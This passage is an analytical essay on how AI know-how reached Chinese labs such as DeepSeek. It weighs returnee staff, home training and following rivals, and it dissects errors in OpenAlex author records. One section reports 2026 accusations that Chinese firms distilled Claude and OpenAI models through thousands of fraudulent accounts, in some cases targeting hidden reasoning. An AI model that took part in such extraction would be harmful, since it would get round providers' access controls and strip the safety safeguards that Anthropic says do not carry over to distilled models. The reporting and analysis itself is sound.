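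Companies benefited when they hired from firms with few layers of management and a habit of rapid experiment, and hardly benefited when they hired from others. Wang and colleagues attribute this to such firms producing generalists. If they are right, the recruits were valuable for broad skills learned on the job, rather than for inborn talent or secrets. But most of the companies in the data use AI in ordinary business, so the result may not apply to laboratories that train frontier models.

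In October 2025 Meta laid off more than 600 people from its AI division. Wang and colleagues treat this as a sign that top talent alone does not make an organisation capable, but the evidence is ambiguous because the people laid off may not have been the ones Meta had just hired at such expense.

Comparing recruits from secretive and open laboratories would better separate the value of secrets from the value of ability. Secrets lose their value once published, so any premium employers pay for them should fall after publication and be low for recruits from companies that publish most of their methods. DeepSeek publishes most of its methods, and rivals still want its staff. This suggests that they want ability and experience, although DeepSeek does withhold some details, such as the proportions of its training data.

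DeepSeek's precautions also suggest that it thinks its people are valuable. Liang reportedly demanded that investors not poach its staff, and press reports in March 2025 said that some employees had handed in their passports and could no longer travel abroad freely. The company may have feared that they would reveal unpublished work or take jobs elsewhere. The Chinese authorities may equally have feared that a foreign government would detain or question them. Either way, these restrictions concern what DeepSeek's staff know now, so they don't show whether the staff first learned it from someone trained abroad.

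### Whether any evidence could refute the view

Critics can fairly object that this view explains every possible result. If a laboratory with many returnees succeeds, proponents can credit the returnees, and if one without them succeeds, they can point to an employee's past internship at Microsoft, or to a supervisor, or that supervisor's own supervisor, who studied in Canada. Modern computer science developed largely in America and Europe, so anyone who searches far enough back will find a foreign link.

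Four of R1's 18 core contributors, or 22 per cent, had been at Microsoft. If about a fifth of all ambitious Chinese students in the field had passed through MSRA, that share would be typical. The link could help to explain why DeepSeek did better than other laboratories only if it were more common in successful laboratories than in unsuccessful ones.

Defenders of the view can answer by saying in advance which contacts count. A reasonable rule would count only people who had worked on the relevant problem at a leading laboratory, reached the Chinese team before it solved the problem, and worked with the people who solved it. Few of the cases above pass. Gou and Shao meet most of this standard for mathematical reasoning, if MSRA counts as a leading laboratory, but not for training a very large base model. Pan's internship at Nvidia and Xiong's years in Tokyo and Waterloo fall far short of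 it.

Under such a rule, several findings would count against the view. One would be that, among laboratories with similar computing power, those with more qualifying contacts did no better. If the view is right, for instance, StepFun's many MSRA veterans should have given it an advantage over DeepSeek, unless it lacked something else. Another would be a detailed record, including notebooks and failed runs, showing that a Chinese team worked out a difficult skill for itself. V4's engineers may have worked out their remedies for unstable training for themselves, since they reported that they did not know why the remedies worked.

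The internship restrictions created a natural experiment, because students at the eight universities that MSRA reportedly excluded in 2023 have had to train without its internships. If they go on to do frontier work as often as similar students did before, the internship was not necessary, although they might have found the same personal contact elsewhere. If they fall behind students at comparable universities that kept access, that would support the view in a way that tracing careers backwards cannot.

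## The view that catching up is easier than leading

Some observers accept that Chinese laboratories build excellent models with mostly home-trained staff, but doubt that this shows much about how know-how spreads. They argue that DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals have so far solved problems that others had solved first. Solving a problem for the first time may take knowledge that is not needed to solve it again, and a follower's success cannot show whether that knowledge spreads without people to carry it.

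If catching up is easier than leading, DeepSeek still refutes the strong claim that nobody gets near the frontier without colleagues who learned their craft there, but it doesn't show whether anyone can get ahead of the frontier without such colleagues.

### A tour of Chinese laboratories

Nathan Lambert makes the best-informed case for this view. He leads work on the later stages of model training at the Allen Institute for AI in the United States. In late April and early May 2026, he toured most of the leading Chinese laboratories with a group of Western writers. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he calls the companies "perfect fast-followers".

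Lambert's reasons concern working habits. A good model comes from meticulous work on everything from the data to the reinforcement learning code. Each part can yield a small improvement, but the parts have to fit together, so a team must sometimes set aside a brilliant colleague's idea for the sake of the model. He thinks Chinese researchers accept this more readily than Americans, whose careers benefit more from promoting their own work. His example is Meta's Llama team, which is rumoured to have collapsed under such conflicts.

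He also found that a large share of the core contributors were students. Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026), by another member of the group, describes internships that last one or two years and give students full access to data and computing. Most of these interns came from Chinese universities and had not studied abroad. The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic offer no internships, according to Lambert. He thinks newcomers have an advantage because the field's main methods have changed several times in a few years and students have fewer old assumptions to drop.

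So far this supports Liang's belief in hiring for ability over experience. But Lambert adds that the talent he met is well suited to problems with "a proof of concept elsewhere". Leaders at the more academic laboratories told him they wanted to encourage more original research. Some technical leaders doubted this would happen soon, since it would mean redesigning education and incentives. Yao Shunyu of Tencent has a similar worry.

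Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, an account of the same tour, puts more weight on the laboratories' dependence on Western work. Some technicians used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build their own models. One researcher took cues on safety from METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, and another judged new models by Western evaluations because Chinese benchmarks had a reputation for being unreliable. It concludes that the cliché that America innovates and China imitates is tired but still useful, though it accepts that the Chinese laboratories have made real advances in efficiency.

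These accounts come from a single trip on which the visitors met only a few people at each company, and Lingua Sinica warns that the hosts were trying to make a good impression. A reader who said they worked at one of the laboratories commented under Lambert's article that the rivalry between laboratories was real and that people had probably hidden it from a visitor. A shortage of chips could also explain what the accounts attribute to culture. Lambert reports that every laboratory wanted more Nvidia chips than it could get, and a company short of computing power has good reason to use it on ideas that have already worked, whatever its researchers' temperament.

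### How a follower saves effort

A follower knows from the start that the goal is achievable. A company that attempts something new may spend years on it before finding that it is impossible, and this risk makes it hard to raise money and justify the work. High-Flyer experimented with several technologies, including self-driving cars, before it took up language models. According to Lingua Sinica, Liang has said that he decided to hire language-model researchers only after ChatGPT became popular in late 2022.

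The follower also learns which research directions succeeded, even if the leader keeps the details secret. When OpenAI released a model that reasoned at length before answering, every other laboratory learned that this approach was worth pursuing.

A small example shows how much such a hint can save. Suppose ten research directions look equally promising, exactly one of them works, and each costs the same to try. A leader tries them one after another in random order. The working direction is equally likely to come first, second or in any other place, so the expected number of trials is

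$$\frac{1 + 2 + \cdots + 10}{10} = 5.5$$

A follower who knows which direction worked needs one trial, 82 per cent fewer than expected without that knowledge. Knowing only that the answer is among three of the ten still reduces the expected number of trials to two.

The example assumes that a trial in the right direction always succeeds, but it can fail if the follower lacks tacit knowledge. A follower that succeeds only one time in five needs five trials on average, nearly as many as a leader needs if it has the skill to make the right direction work first time. Collins's laser builders lacked such skill when they had only the circuit diagram, and the Soviet bomb programme was no faster than the American one it copied. Whether following is easier than leading therefore depends on how much of the skill a follower already has or can learn from what others publish.

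An AI follower can learn a great deal from published papers, code and open weights. DeepSeek's first general model reused the architecture of Meta's Llama. Lambert wrote in November 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025) that many Chinese companies had needed only six months to get roughly level with the best open models. Some had started building large models only after DeepSeek. They could read DeepSeek's papers and download its models, but they could also hire engineers from other Chinese companies, so their speed does not show that papers and models alone were enough.

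### Learning from a rival's answers

A follower's remaining advantage is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The developer sends a large number of questions to a strong model, the teacher, and collects its answers. It then trains a weaker model, the student, to give a high probability to each word of those answers. In symbols, training reduces the quantity

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

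where $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the teacher's answer, and $p$ is the probability that the student gives to that token after seeing everything before it. A teacher can also grade the student's own answers, and the student then learns from the grades.

Companies routinely use distillation to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. A student model can learn how its teacher breaks a problem into steps, when it uses a tool and how it checks its work, even if nobody can explain these skills or knows that the teacher has them. Distillation can therefore carry something close to tacit knowledge from one company to another without anyone changing jobs. If it accounts for much of the Chinese laboratories' success, that counts against both the idea that know-how must arrive with people and the idea that these laboratories succeeded by their own efforts.

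In distillation, the teacher model's answers show what it does but very little about how engineers built it. They do not contain the proportions of the training data, the design of the network or the way to fix a training run that is going wrong. The student's developer still has to train a capable base model first, and a student that only imitates will not usually surpass its teacher. Distillation also requires an existing model to learn from, so it helps followers but not a laboratory that is already ahead.

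People disagree about how widely the gains from distillation spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company's own research found improvements even on subjects that the collected answers hardly touched, because general reasoning helps with almost every task. The company adds that its safeguards against misuse do not carry over. According to ASIS International, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, made a narrower claim in an April 2026 memo, that distillation lets foreign companies release products that seem comparable on select benchmarks. Both may be right, because a student model could gain in general reasoning and still do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

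### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI began to complain privately about DeepSeek soon after R1 appeared. In a memo to a congressional committee on 12 February 2026, which the Taipei Times (2026) covered, it accused the company of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. In September Anthropic gave much higher counts and named more companies, including the technology group Alibaba.

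| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |

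Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports that OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reports that the alleged campaign involved 16,000 requests from 4,000 accounts and targeted the reasoning that OpenAI's models do not show users.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied publicly to the February charges when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Kratsios alleged that the company had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied that month with a joke, which Wallstreetcn's *White House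 Official Accuses Kimi of Copying Anthropic; Kimi Employee Hits Back* reproduces. He said that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a world record by researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days.

Xia's timing argument is good against the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers. It is weaker against the claim that Moonshot made limited use of them in the last days of training, and it does not apply to the use of older models. In February, more than four months before the release date Xia gave for Fable, Anthropic had already reported Moonshot's use of Claude, and most of the campaigns Anthropic described in September targeted its Opus models.

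Others were cautious or unconvinced. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. Researchers interviewed for Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, pointed to the lack of evidence, and some praised K3's technical innovations. In the Chinese government's first direct response, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the ministry dismissed the charges as baseless and said that many American companies distil Chinese models. It offered no evidence for this, but the practice is not confined to China. When Elon Musk was asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, he answered "Partly", according to testimony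 quoted in DSHR's Blog (2026).

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have the server records, so outsiders cannot check how they traced accounts to particular companies. Both also compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses the episode to argue for chip export controls it has long supported. Still, Anthropic says it matched account data to specific DeepSeek researchers and to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It is unlikely to have invented such specific evidence, and several Chinese companies probably did train on Claude's answers.

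The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much they helped. If the average exchange was 5,000 tokens long, which is a guess, DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges would total about 60 billion tokens, or 0.2 per cent of the text used to train V4. But the later stages of training use far less data, and a small amount can matter a great deal there, as it did in Gou and Shao's work on mathematics at Microsoft.

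DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, so whatever it collected in July could have improved only later models. For the work before V4, Anthropic counted 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, the fewest of the three companies it named in February.

*Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025 along with its peer-review exchange. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged some indirect learning from those models, because R1's base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by other AI systems. Referees can question such statements but cannot audit trillions of tokens of unpublished training data, so the exchange makes deliberate copying less likely without ruling it out.

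### Inventions with no finished model to copy

Imitation does not explain everything these companies have done. In V2, DeepSeek introduced latent attention, which no earlier public model had used and which cuts the memory needed for long texts. It also developed its own form of the mixture-of-experts design. Moonshot's best-known contribution concerns the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. The company modified Muon, which the American researcher Keller Jordan had published after trying it on small models, to train the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 in 2025.

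Distillation could not have supplied any of this, because a rival model's answers do not reveal its attention design or optimiser. American companies may have had similar designs in private, but engineers in Hangzhou and Beijing could not inspect them. They started from published ideas and had to find out for themselves what worked at full scale.

People who see Chinese laboratories as followers can reply that these were improvements to systems that researchers already knew how to build. The memory problem was familiar, and a team could measure within days whether a new design used less memory without giving worse answers. Deciding to devote a year's computing to an ability that no system has yet shown may take a different kind of judgement.

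The distinction between leading and catching up is real, but it is easy to abuse. A person could describe every Chinese advance as a refinement of something American. ChatGPT also builds on earlier work, the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, yet people don't generally call OpenAI a follower for using it. To apply the distinction fairly, supporters of the view should say in advance what would count as leading. One reasonable standard is that a Chinese laboratory demonstrates a major new ability before anyone else, and American companies then copy it.

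If many years passed without a home-trained team taking the lead, the reason would still be unclear. Exploring ten research directions takes more computing power than following one, so a laboratory with few chips might never lead even if its researchers knew how.

### Three facts in dispute

Much of the argument between the three views comes down to matters of fact:

1. Who is on the teams? If veterans of leading foreign laboratories are rare even among the central authors of DeepSeek's papers, the case for know-how arriving with people has to rest on indirect contacts, which are much harder to trace. If they are common there, the case for home training loses its best example. The argument about followers does not depend on the answer, since a follower may be home-trained or not.
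2. Can outsiders rebuild an unpublished method without help from an insider? Success would count against the idea that know-how has to travel with people. But those who stress the ease of following also expect success, provided that the outsiders have seen the method's results, so it would leave open whether the same team could have invented the method.
3. What does the remaining gap consist of? If it is computing power, as Liang believes, more chips should close it. Missing know-how would keep it open until experienced people arrived or the leaders published more. If Chinese laboratories are behind simply because they wait for someone else to go first, the gap should persist even when they have both the chips and the experienced people.

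## What records of DeepSeek's authors show

DeepSeek does not publish a list of its staff, but its papers name their contributors. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston have twice looked up these names in a catalogue of academic publications to see where they had worked. The claim that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers have never left China comes from these two studies. It is fairly reliable as a rough figure, but the underlying records contain the wrong career history for several people, almost certainly including the company's founder.

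### How the two studies counted

The catalogue is OpenAlex, a free database run by the non-profit OurResearch. Its software groups papers that seem to share an author into one profile and takes the author's employers from the institutions printed on those papers. Zegart and Johnston collected the profiles in February 2025, and their scripts turned each one into a sequence of countries. An author whose papers list only Chinese institutions has a China-only record.

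The first study covered the papers on DeepSeek's first general model and on V2, Coder-V2, V3 and R1. The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update added those on V3.2 and V4.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| China-only records | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Authors with any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
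| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

Of the 49 authors with American ties in 2025, 31 had them for one year, nine for two to four years and nine for longer. All but four of the 201 authors had at some time belonged to a Chinese institution. Those four had also contributed to DeepSeek's papers, so OpenAlex evidently does not always record DeepSeek as an employer.

The fall from 55.2 to 53.5 per cent is small compared with the uncertainty from missing records. In 2026, 85 of the 356 authors had no known affiliation. The China-only share of the whole group would be 41 per cent if none of them were home-trained and 65 per cent if all were. The higher figure is more plausible. In the first study, the ten people who had a profile but no institution averaged only 4.4 publications, so most were probably beginners, and DeepSeek recruited its beginners largely from Chinese universities.

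The author lists also include people who did no research. V3's paper has 197 authors, of whom 30 only annotated data (labelled or wrote examples for the model to learn from) and 17 worked in business and compliance. Together they make up 24 per cent of the list, compared with 31 per cent for V2. DeepSeek's first paper left 53 people in such roles off its author list, but 40 of them were listed as authors on later papers. Counting an annotator who has never left China raises the China-only share but doesn't show who solved the technical problems.

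### The 31 people on every paper

One way to exclude the support staff is to look only at the 31 people who contributed to every paper, whom Zegart and Johnston call the Key Team. All of them worked in research and engineering, and one also did annotation.

In the 2026 update, only ten of the 31 (32 per cent) have China-only records, compared with 53.5 per cent of the whole group. Taken at face value, this suggests that DeepSeek has a mostly home-trained workforce around a core with foreign experience, which would be good evidence that know-how arrived with people.

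But being on every paper indicates long service more than importance. Only eight of R1's 18 core contributors belong to the Key Team, and the eight do not include Yu Wu, the head of alignment.

The number of Key Team members with China-only records also fell, from 14 of the 28 with known affiliations in the 2025 study to ten in the update. The two Key Teams should consist of the same people, because anyone on all seven papers must have been on the first five, and only 31 people were. One or two members may have listed a foreign institution on a new paper, but a change in the catalogue or the matching is more likely. The update also puts the team's earlier median at roughly 700 citations, whereas the 2025 study gave 501.

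### Namesakes in the catalogue

The 2025 study lists the 65 American institutions to which DeepSeek's authors had ties. At least ten are hospitals, medical centres or drug companies, including Pfizer, Amgen and Boston Children's Hospital. The list also includes a maker of fuel cells and Zero to Three, a charity for infants. Computer scientists do sometimes work in hospitals, but ties to ORCID, which issues identification numbers to researchers, and Creative Commons, which writes copyright licences, are harder to believe. Both names appear in the small print of many papers, and OpenAlex's software probably recorded them as employers by mistake.

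Most of the others probably belong to namesakes. A Chinese name written in Latin letters loses the characters and tones that tell people apart, so many researchers can share one spelling. If the software combines two of them into one profile, it can credit a programmer in Hangzhou with a chemist's years in New Jersey. The risk of error is especially high for an annotator who had published nothing before joining DeepSeek, because any earlier paper in that person's profile must be someone else's.

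The table compares the places that Zegart and Johnston's study lists for eight members of the Key Team with what is known of their education and early work. The differences show how large the problem is. Xie's details come from his website, and most of the others' come from College Towns, which searched for the CVs and personal pages of DeepSeek's staff.

| Key Team member | Ties outside mainland China in the 2025 study | Education and early work |
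|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | Repeated moves between China and the United States | Both degrees from Zhejiang University |
| Zhenda Xie | Eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Optica | First degree in China, 2018; Microsoft intern, 2018–2023; Tsinghua doctorate, 2023 |
| Daya Guo | Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute; Microsoft Research in Britain | Sun Yat-sen University, 2014–2023; Microsoft Research Asia intern, 2017–2023 |
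| Peiyi Wang | Boston College | Tianjin University; Peking University doctorate |
| Qihao Zhu | Carnegie Mellon University; Singapore | Peking University doctorate |
| Zhihong Shao | University of Michigan | Beihang University; Tsinghua doctorate |
| Dejian Yang | Pharmaron in Britain; University of Technology Sydney | Linked to a laboratory at Beihang; degrees unknown |
| Junxiao Song | South Korea | Zhejiang University; doctorate in Hong Kong |

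Xie's case is the clearest. By his own dates, he went straight from a Chinese first degree to a Chinese doctorate and an internship in Beijing, which leaves no room for eight years in America. Under his name, dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a paper on sending quantum encryption keys by drone alongside the computer-vision papers he wrote at Microsoft. Quantum encryption of this kind is a branch of optics, and Optica is a scientific society for optics, so the years at UCLA very probably belong to a second Zhenda Xie, a physicist.

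This mistake affects one of the study's main points. Zegart and Johnston say the nine authors with five or more years in America include some of the most influential in the group, and Xie is one of the three they name. Another is given as "B. Zhang", with only an initial and one of the most common surnames in China.

Liang's record is almost certainly wrong too. The study treats his supposed moves as a sign of "enduring cross-border collaboration", but he earned both his degrees in Hangzhou and then built a hedge fund known for its local team. Guo worked for Microsoft in China, but OpenAlex seems to have attributed some of that work to the company's British laboratory.

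The remaining cases are less certain. College Towns lists degrees and mentions only a few other stays, so Zhu or Shao could have visited an American university for some months. Peiyi Wang's record is doubtful because the study classifies him as having moved to the United States and stayed there, although he was a core contributor to R1 when it came out. It classifies Bingxuan Wang the same way, although Tencent later hired him from DeepSeek. Song's South Korean tie looks like an error, but a corrected record would still not be China-only because the study treats Hong Kong as separate from China.

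Moving only Liang, Xie and Guo to the home-trained group raises it from 14 to 17 of the 28 people in the 2025 core, or 61 per cent. Also moving Wang, Zhu and Shao raises it to 20, or 71 per cent. The study therefore does not show that the core has more foreign experience than the rest of the staff.

It also gives no good reason to doubt Liang's remark that the V2 team was "all local". Of these eight, only Song clearly studied outside mainland China, and he did so in Hong Kong.

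### How often OpenAlex confuses people

A few bad records do not establish an error rate. The most relevant measurement comes from Zhao and Chen's *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (2025). They used AI agents to identify the papers written by each of 900 scholars in China who had been corresponding authors in leading journals between 2019 and 2023, then compared the results with OpenAlex.

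Of the 900 scholars, 87 had more than one profile and 72 had none. OpenAlex held papers by 851 of them, but only 657 had profiles containing any of their own papers. Of 900 American scholars, 54 had several profiles and 108 had none, so the problem is not confined to Chinese names. Zhao and Chen describe OpenAlex's precision, the share of papers in a profile that belong to that person, as "not high" in any region they tested. They give the example of Zhiguo Zhang, a name probably shared by three people at unrelated institutions.

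These results cannot be used directly as an error rate for DeepSeek. A profile can contain another researcher's papers without gaining a foreign address, because that researcher may also work in China. Zhao and Chen studied journal authors in several sciences, whereas AI researchers publish mostly at conferences and on preprint sites. In information and electronics, the subject closest to AI, Zhao and Chen found that OpenAlex recovered more than 90 per cent of scholars' papers.

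The software can also identify the right person but assign the wrong institution. OpenAlex reports in *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* that its matching is more than 98 per cent precise for most academic institutions, but less precise for companies and small institutes. For example, the software linked the Optical Sciences Center at the University of Arizona to an unrelated company called Optical Sciences. OpenAlex advises anyone screening researchers for foreign ties to treat a match as a lead and check it by hand.

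Even a low error rate matters when one wrong paper is enough to end a China-only record. Suppose each paper has a probability $q$ of adding a false foreign tie, independently of the others. A home-trained author with $n$ papers then has a false tie with probability

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

The median DeepSeek author in the 2025 study had 24 works, and the median Key Team member had 51. Suppose, for illustration, that $q$, the chance that any one work adds a false foreign tie, were 1 per cent. Then 21 per cent of home-trained authors with 24 works would have at least one false foreign tie, as would 40 per cent of those with 51. People with longer records will therefore seem more international even if none of them has been abroad. The actual errors are clustered, because mistaking an author for a namesake adds the namesake's whole career at once, but they bias the results in the same direction.

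The possibility that some profiles combine two people also weakens the finding that authors with American ties were the most accomplished. In 2025 those authors had a median of 57 works and 565 citations, compared with 24 and 249 for the whole group. A combined profile has more papers, citations and countries than either person would have alone, so merging by itself would produce this pattern. A median of 57 works would also be remarkable for a staff mostly under 30.

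Another weakness of the citation counts is that every author of a famous paper receives all of its citations. An annotator on the R1 paper gained as many citations from it as the person who designed its training method. The median more than doubled between the two studies, in part because other researchers cited DeepSeek's own work so quickly. Citations are therefore a poor guide to how experienced the staff were when they joined, and the comparison that favoured DeepSeek's core team over OpenAI's o1 authors deserves less weight.

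OpenAlex still had these problems at the time of the second study. In May, Augustyn (2026) told other OpenAlex users, in *Significant errors in author information*, that his team had found several merged profiles after checking only a few papers. One combined a metallurgist named Miaosen Pang with someone who studied proteins. Another user quoted OpenAlex's promise to completely rewrite its name matching by the end of the first quarter, and said he had seen some improvement. If OpenAlex changed its matching between the two studies, that could explain why four members of the Key Team lost their China-only records.

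### What publications leave out

Publication records can also make a researcher who studied or worked abroad look home-trained, because they show only where a person wrote papers. Many students finish a master's degree abroad without publishing anything, and visiting students often list only their home university on a paper. Zijun Liu, who contributed to R1 and later left DeepSeek, was a visiting doctoral student at Stanford, but OpenAlex would show this only if he had listed Stanford as an affiliation on a paper.

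Jobs in industry are the most serious omission. An engineer could spend three years keeping training runs stable at Google or OpenAI and never appear on a paper, because companies keep much of that work secret. That experience would matter most if know-how has to arrive with people. A China-only record may also include years working for an American company, at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing.

### Correcting the count

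The two kinds of error pull in opposite directions, and a short calculation shows how much each one matters. Let $h$ be the true share of home-trained authors. A share $e$ of them wrongly have a foreign tie in the catalogue, and a share $m$ of the mobile authors wrongly have none. The authors with China-only records are then the home-trained people with correct records plus the mobile people whose time abroad is missing:

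$$0.535 = h(1 - e) + (1 - h)m$$

Solving for $h$ gives

$$h = \frac{0.535 - m}{1 - e - m}$$

Nobody has measured $e$ or $m$ for DeepSeek's authors as a whole, so the rates in this table are illustrative.

| Home-trained authors with a false foreign tie ($e$) | $m = 0$ | $m = 0.1$ | $m = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 54% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 62% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 76% | 73% | 67% |

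If the records give a fifth of home-trained authors a false foreign tie and miss no foreign experience, the true home-trained share is 67 per cent. If they instead make a fifth of mobile authors look home-trained and contain no false ties, the share is 42 per cent. If the two error rates are equal, the errors nearly cancel because the observed share is close to a half. It is therefore reasonable to guess that more than half of the authors are home-trained, but the records don't establish it securely.

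The Key Team's records give a rough estimate of $e$. If only Liang, Xie and Guo have false ties, $e$ is three of 17 home-trained members, or 18 per cent. If Wang, Zhu and Shao also have them, it is six of 20, or 30 per cent. Both figures assume that all 14 China-only records were correct. The rate for the whole group may be lower, because most authors have published less than the Key Team, or higher, because the annotators are easily confused with strangers.

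Nothing comparable exists for $m$. To estimate it, someone would have to search for time abroad in the CVs of the people with China-only records.

### Where the mobile authors ended up

According to the 2026 update, 70.3 per cent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Zegart and Johnston treat this as evidence that America is failing to keep the researchers it trains, but their sample consists of people who had worked on a Chinese company's models, nearly all of whom would be in China whatever American universities and employers did. The sample also leaves out most Chinese researchers who went to America and stayed, because they seldom appear on DeepSeek's papers.

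Measuring a retention rate requires starting with people who were in the United States and following them forward. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) tracked 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. When it checked again, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese universities or companies, and three had gone elsewhere. This contradicts the impression that most such researchers return to China, at least among those already established in America. The study does not cover students who went home straight after a degree.

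The 70.3 per cent is puzzlingly low. In the 2025 study, 30 of the 201 authors had a latest affiliation outside China, although they had recently worked on DeepSeek's models. Some may have been interns who left for a doctorate abroad. Others are listed at Boston Children's Hospital or the drug company Otsuka, and these are probably different people with the same names.

The update also reports that the length of a person's stay in America did not predict whether they returned to China. Only 13 people had stayed for five years or more, and if the errors in the first study persist, some of them never went. The data therefore give little support to the conclusion about retention. They better support the conclusion that China trains many capable AI researchers at home, since any false foreign ties would mean the studies undercounted those researchers.

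### A count based on CVs

CVs and personal pages avoid the problem of namesakes almost entirely, because the people they describe, or someone who knows them, wrote them. Ryan Allen, a scholar of higher education who wrote the College Towns post, used such sources for a count in *DeepSeek and AI Innovation* (2025). He took the core contributors named on several DeepSeek papers and the people marked as having left the company. This gave 31 names, although they are not the same 31 as the Key Team.

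Allen found where 22 authors had studied. Only Zizheng Pan and Xingchao Liu, the returnees who worked on VL2, had foreign degrees. The other 20, or 91 per cent, had studied in China, if Song's Hong Kong doctorate counts as Chinese. Nine of the graduate degrees were from Peking University.

Even if all nine people Allen could not trace had foreign degrees, 20 of the 31, or 65 per cent, would still have no foreign degree, which is twice the share of the Key Team with China-only records. The untraced people are also not especially likely to be returnees, because someone who has studied abroad has more reason to keep a page in English, which Allen would have found.

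Allen's search of CVs also gives some evidence about $m$. If the publication records had missed many foreign degrees, he should have found more than two, so unrecorded foreign degrees are probably rare among DeepSeek's leading researchers. Unpublished jobs and short visits abroad could still be common, because Allen set out to record education. He also worked from papers published up to early 2025, so his sample does not cover people who joined for V3.2 or V4.

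The available records show no group of veterans from the leading American laboratories. Google is the only company among the 65 American institutions on Zegart and Johnston's list that trains frontier models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are absent. Only one author is linked to Google, and OpenAlex places that person there in 2025, not before they joined DeepSeek. Allen could find the education of 12 of R1's 18 core contributors, and all 12 had studied in mainland China or Hong Kong. The other six may well have done the same, but neither OpenAlex nor the CVs can rule out a veteran of an American laboratory among them.

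## What one lab can prove and what comparing labs adds

One home-trained team near the frontier is enough to disprove the claim that nobody gets there without veterans of a leading laboratory, but it is little evidence against the weaker claim that such veterans save time or money.

### The argument in numbers

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, shows the difference. Suppose someone gives the strong claim a probability of 0.3, the weak claim 0.4, and the view that publications suffice 0.3. The three are treated as mutually exclusive, so the weak claim here means that veterans help but are not indispensable. Suppose the same person thinks a capable home-trained team would succeed with probability 0.05 if the strong claim is true, 0.5 if the weak claim is true, and 0.8 if publications suffice. The first figure is above zero because an observer may have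 missed a veteran on the team or set too low a bar for what counts as near the frontier.

The overall probability of success is then

$$0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.455$$

Dividing each term by this total gives the revised probability of each view.

| | Strong claim | Weak claim | Publications suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Chance that a home-trained team succeeds | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
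| Probability after one success | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

One success almost rules out the strong claim and leaves the weak claim about as likely as before. The numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever success is very unlikely under the strong claim and fairly likely under the other two.

A failure is stronger evidence than a success for choosing between those two claims. With these numbers, one success multiplies the odds of the weak claim against "publications suffice" by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. One failure by an equally well-equipped home-trained team multiplies them by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. About two successes cancel one failure, yet commentators have written far more about DeepSeek than about the companies that tried and failed.

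### Choosing the winner afterwards

Nobody picked DeepSeek as a test case before it had succeeded. The calculation above assumes that someone chose one home-trained team in advance and waited to see how it did. If 20 such teams tried and the world heard only about the best, the strong claim would have had 20 chances to produce an apparent exception:

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

Under the other two views, at least one success in 20 is practically certain. The evidence then lowers the probability of the strong claim only from 0.30 to 0.22.

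Studying the successful team closely solves part of this problem. If the strong claim is true, any apparent exception must be a mistake, such as an overlooked veteran, and people have now searched DeepSeek's author lists for such a veteran. If their searches cut the chance of a mistake from 0.05 to 0.01 per team, the probability of the strong claim falls to 0.07, even with 20 candidate teams.

The number of attempts is uncertain. By mid-2025 China had released 1,509 of the world's 3,755 AI models, according to Shenzhen Government Online. But one company can release dozens of models, many of them small or adapted from someone else's weights. Far fewer teams can have had the money to try to build a frontier model.

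### A team that was never isolated

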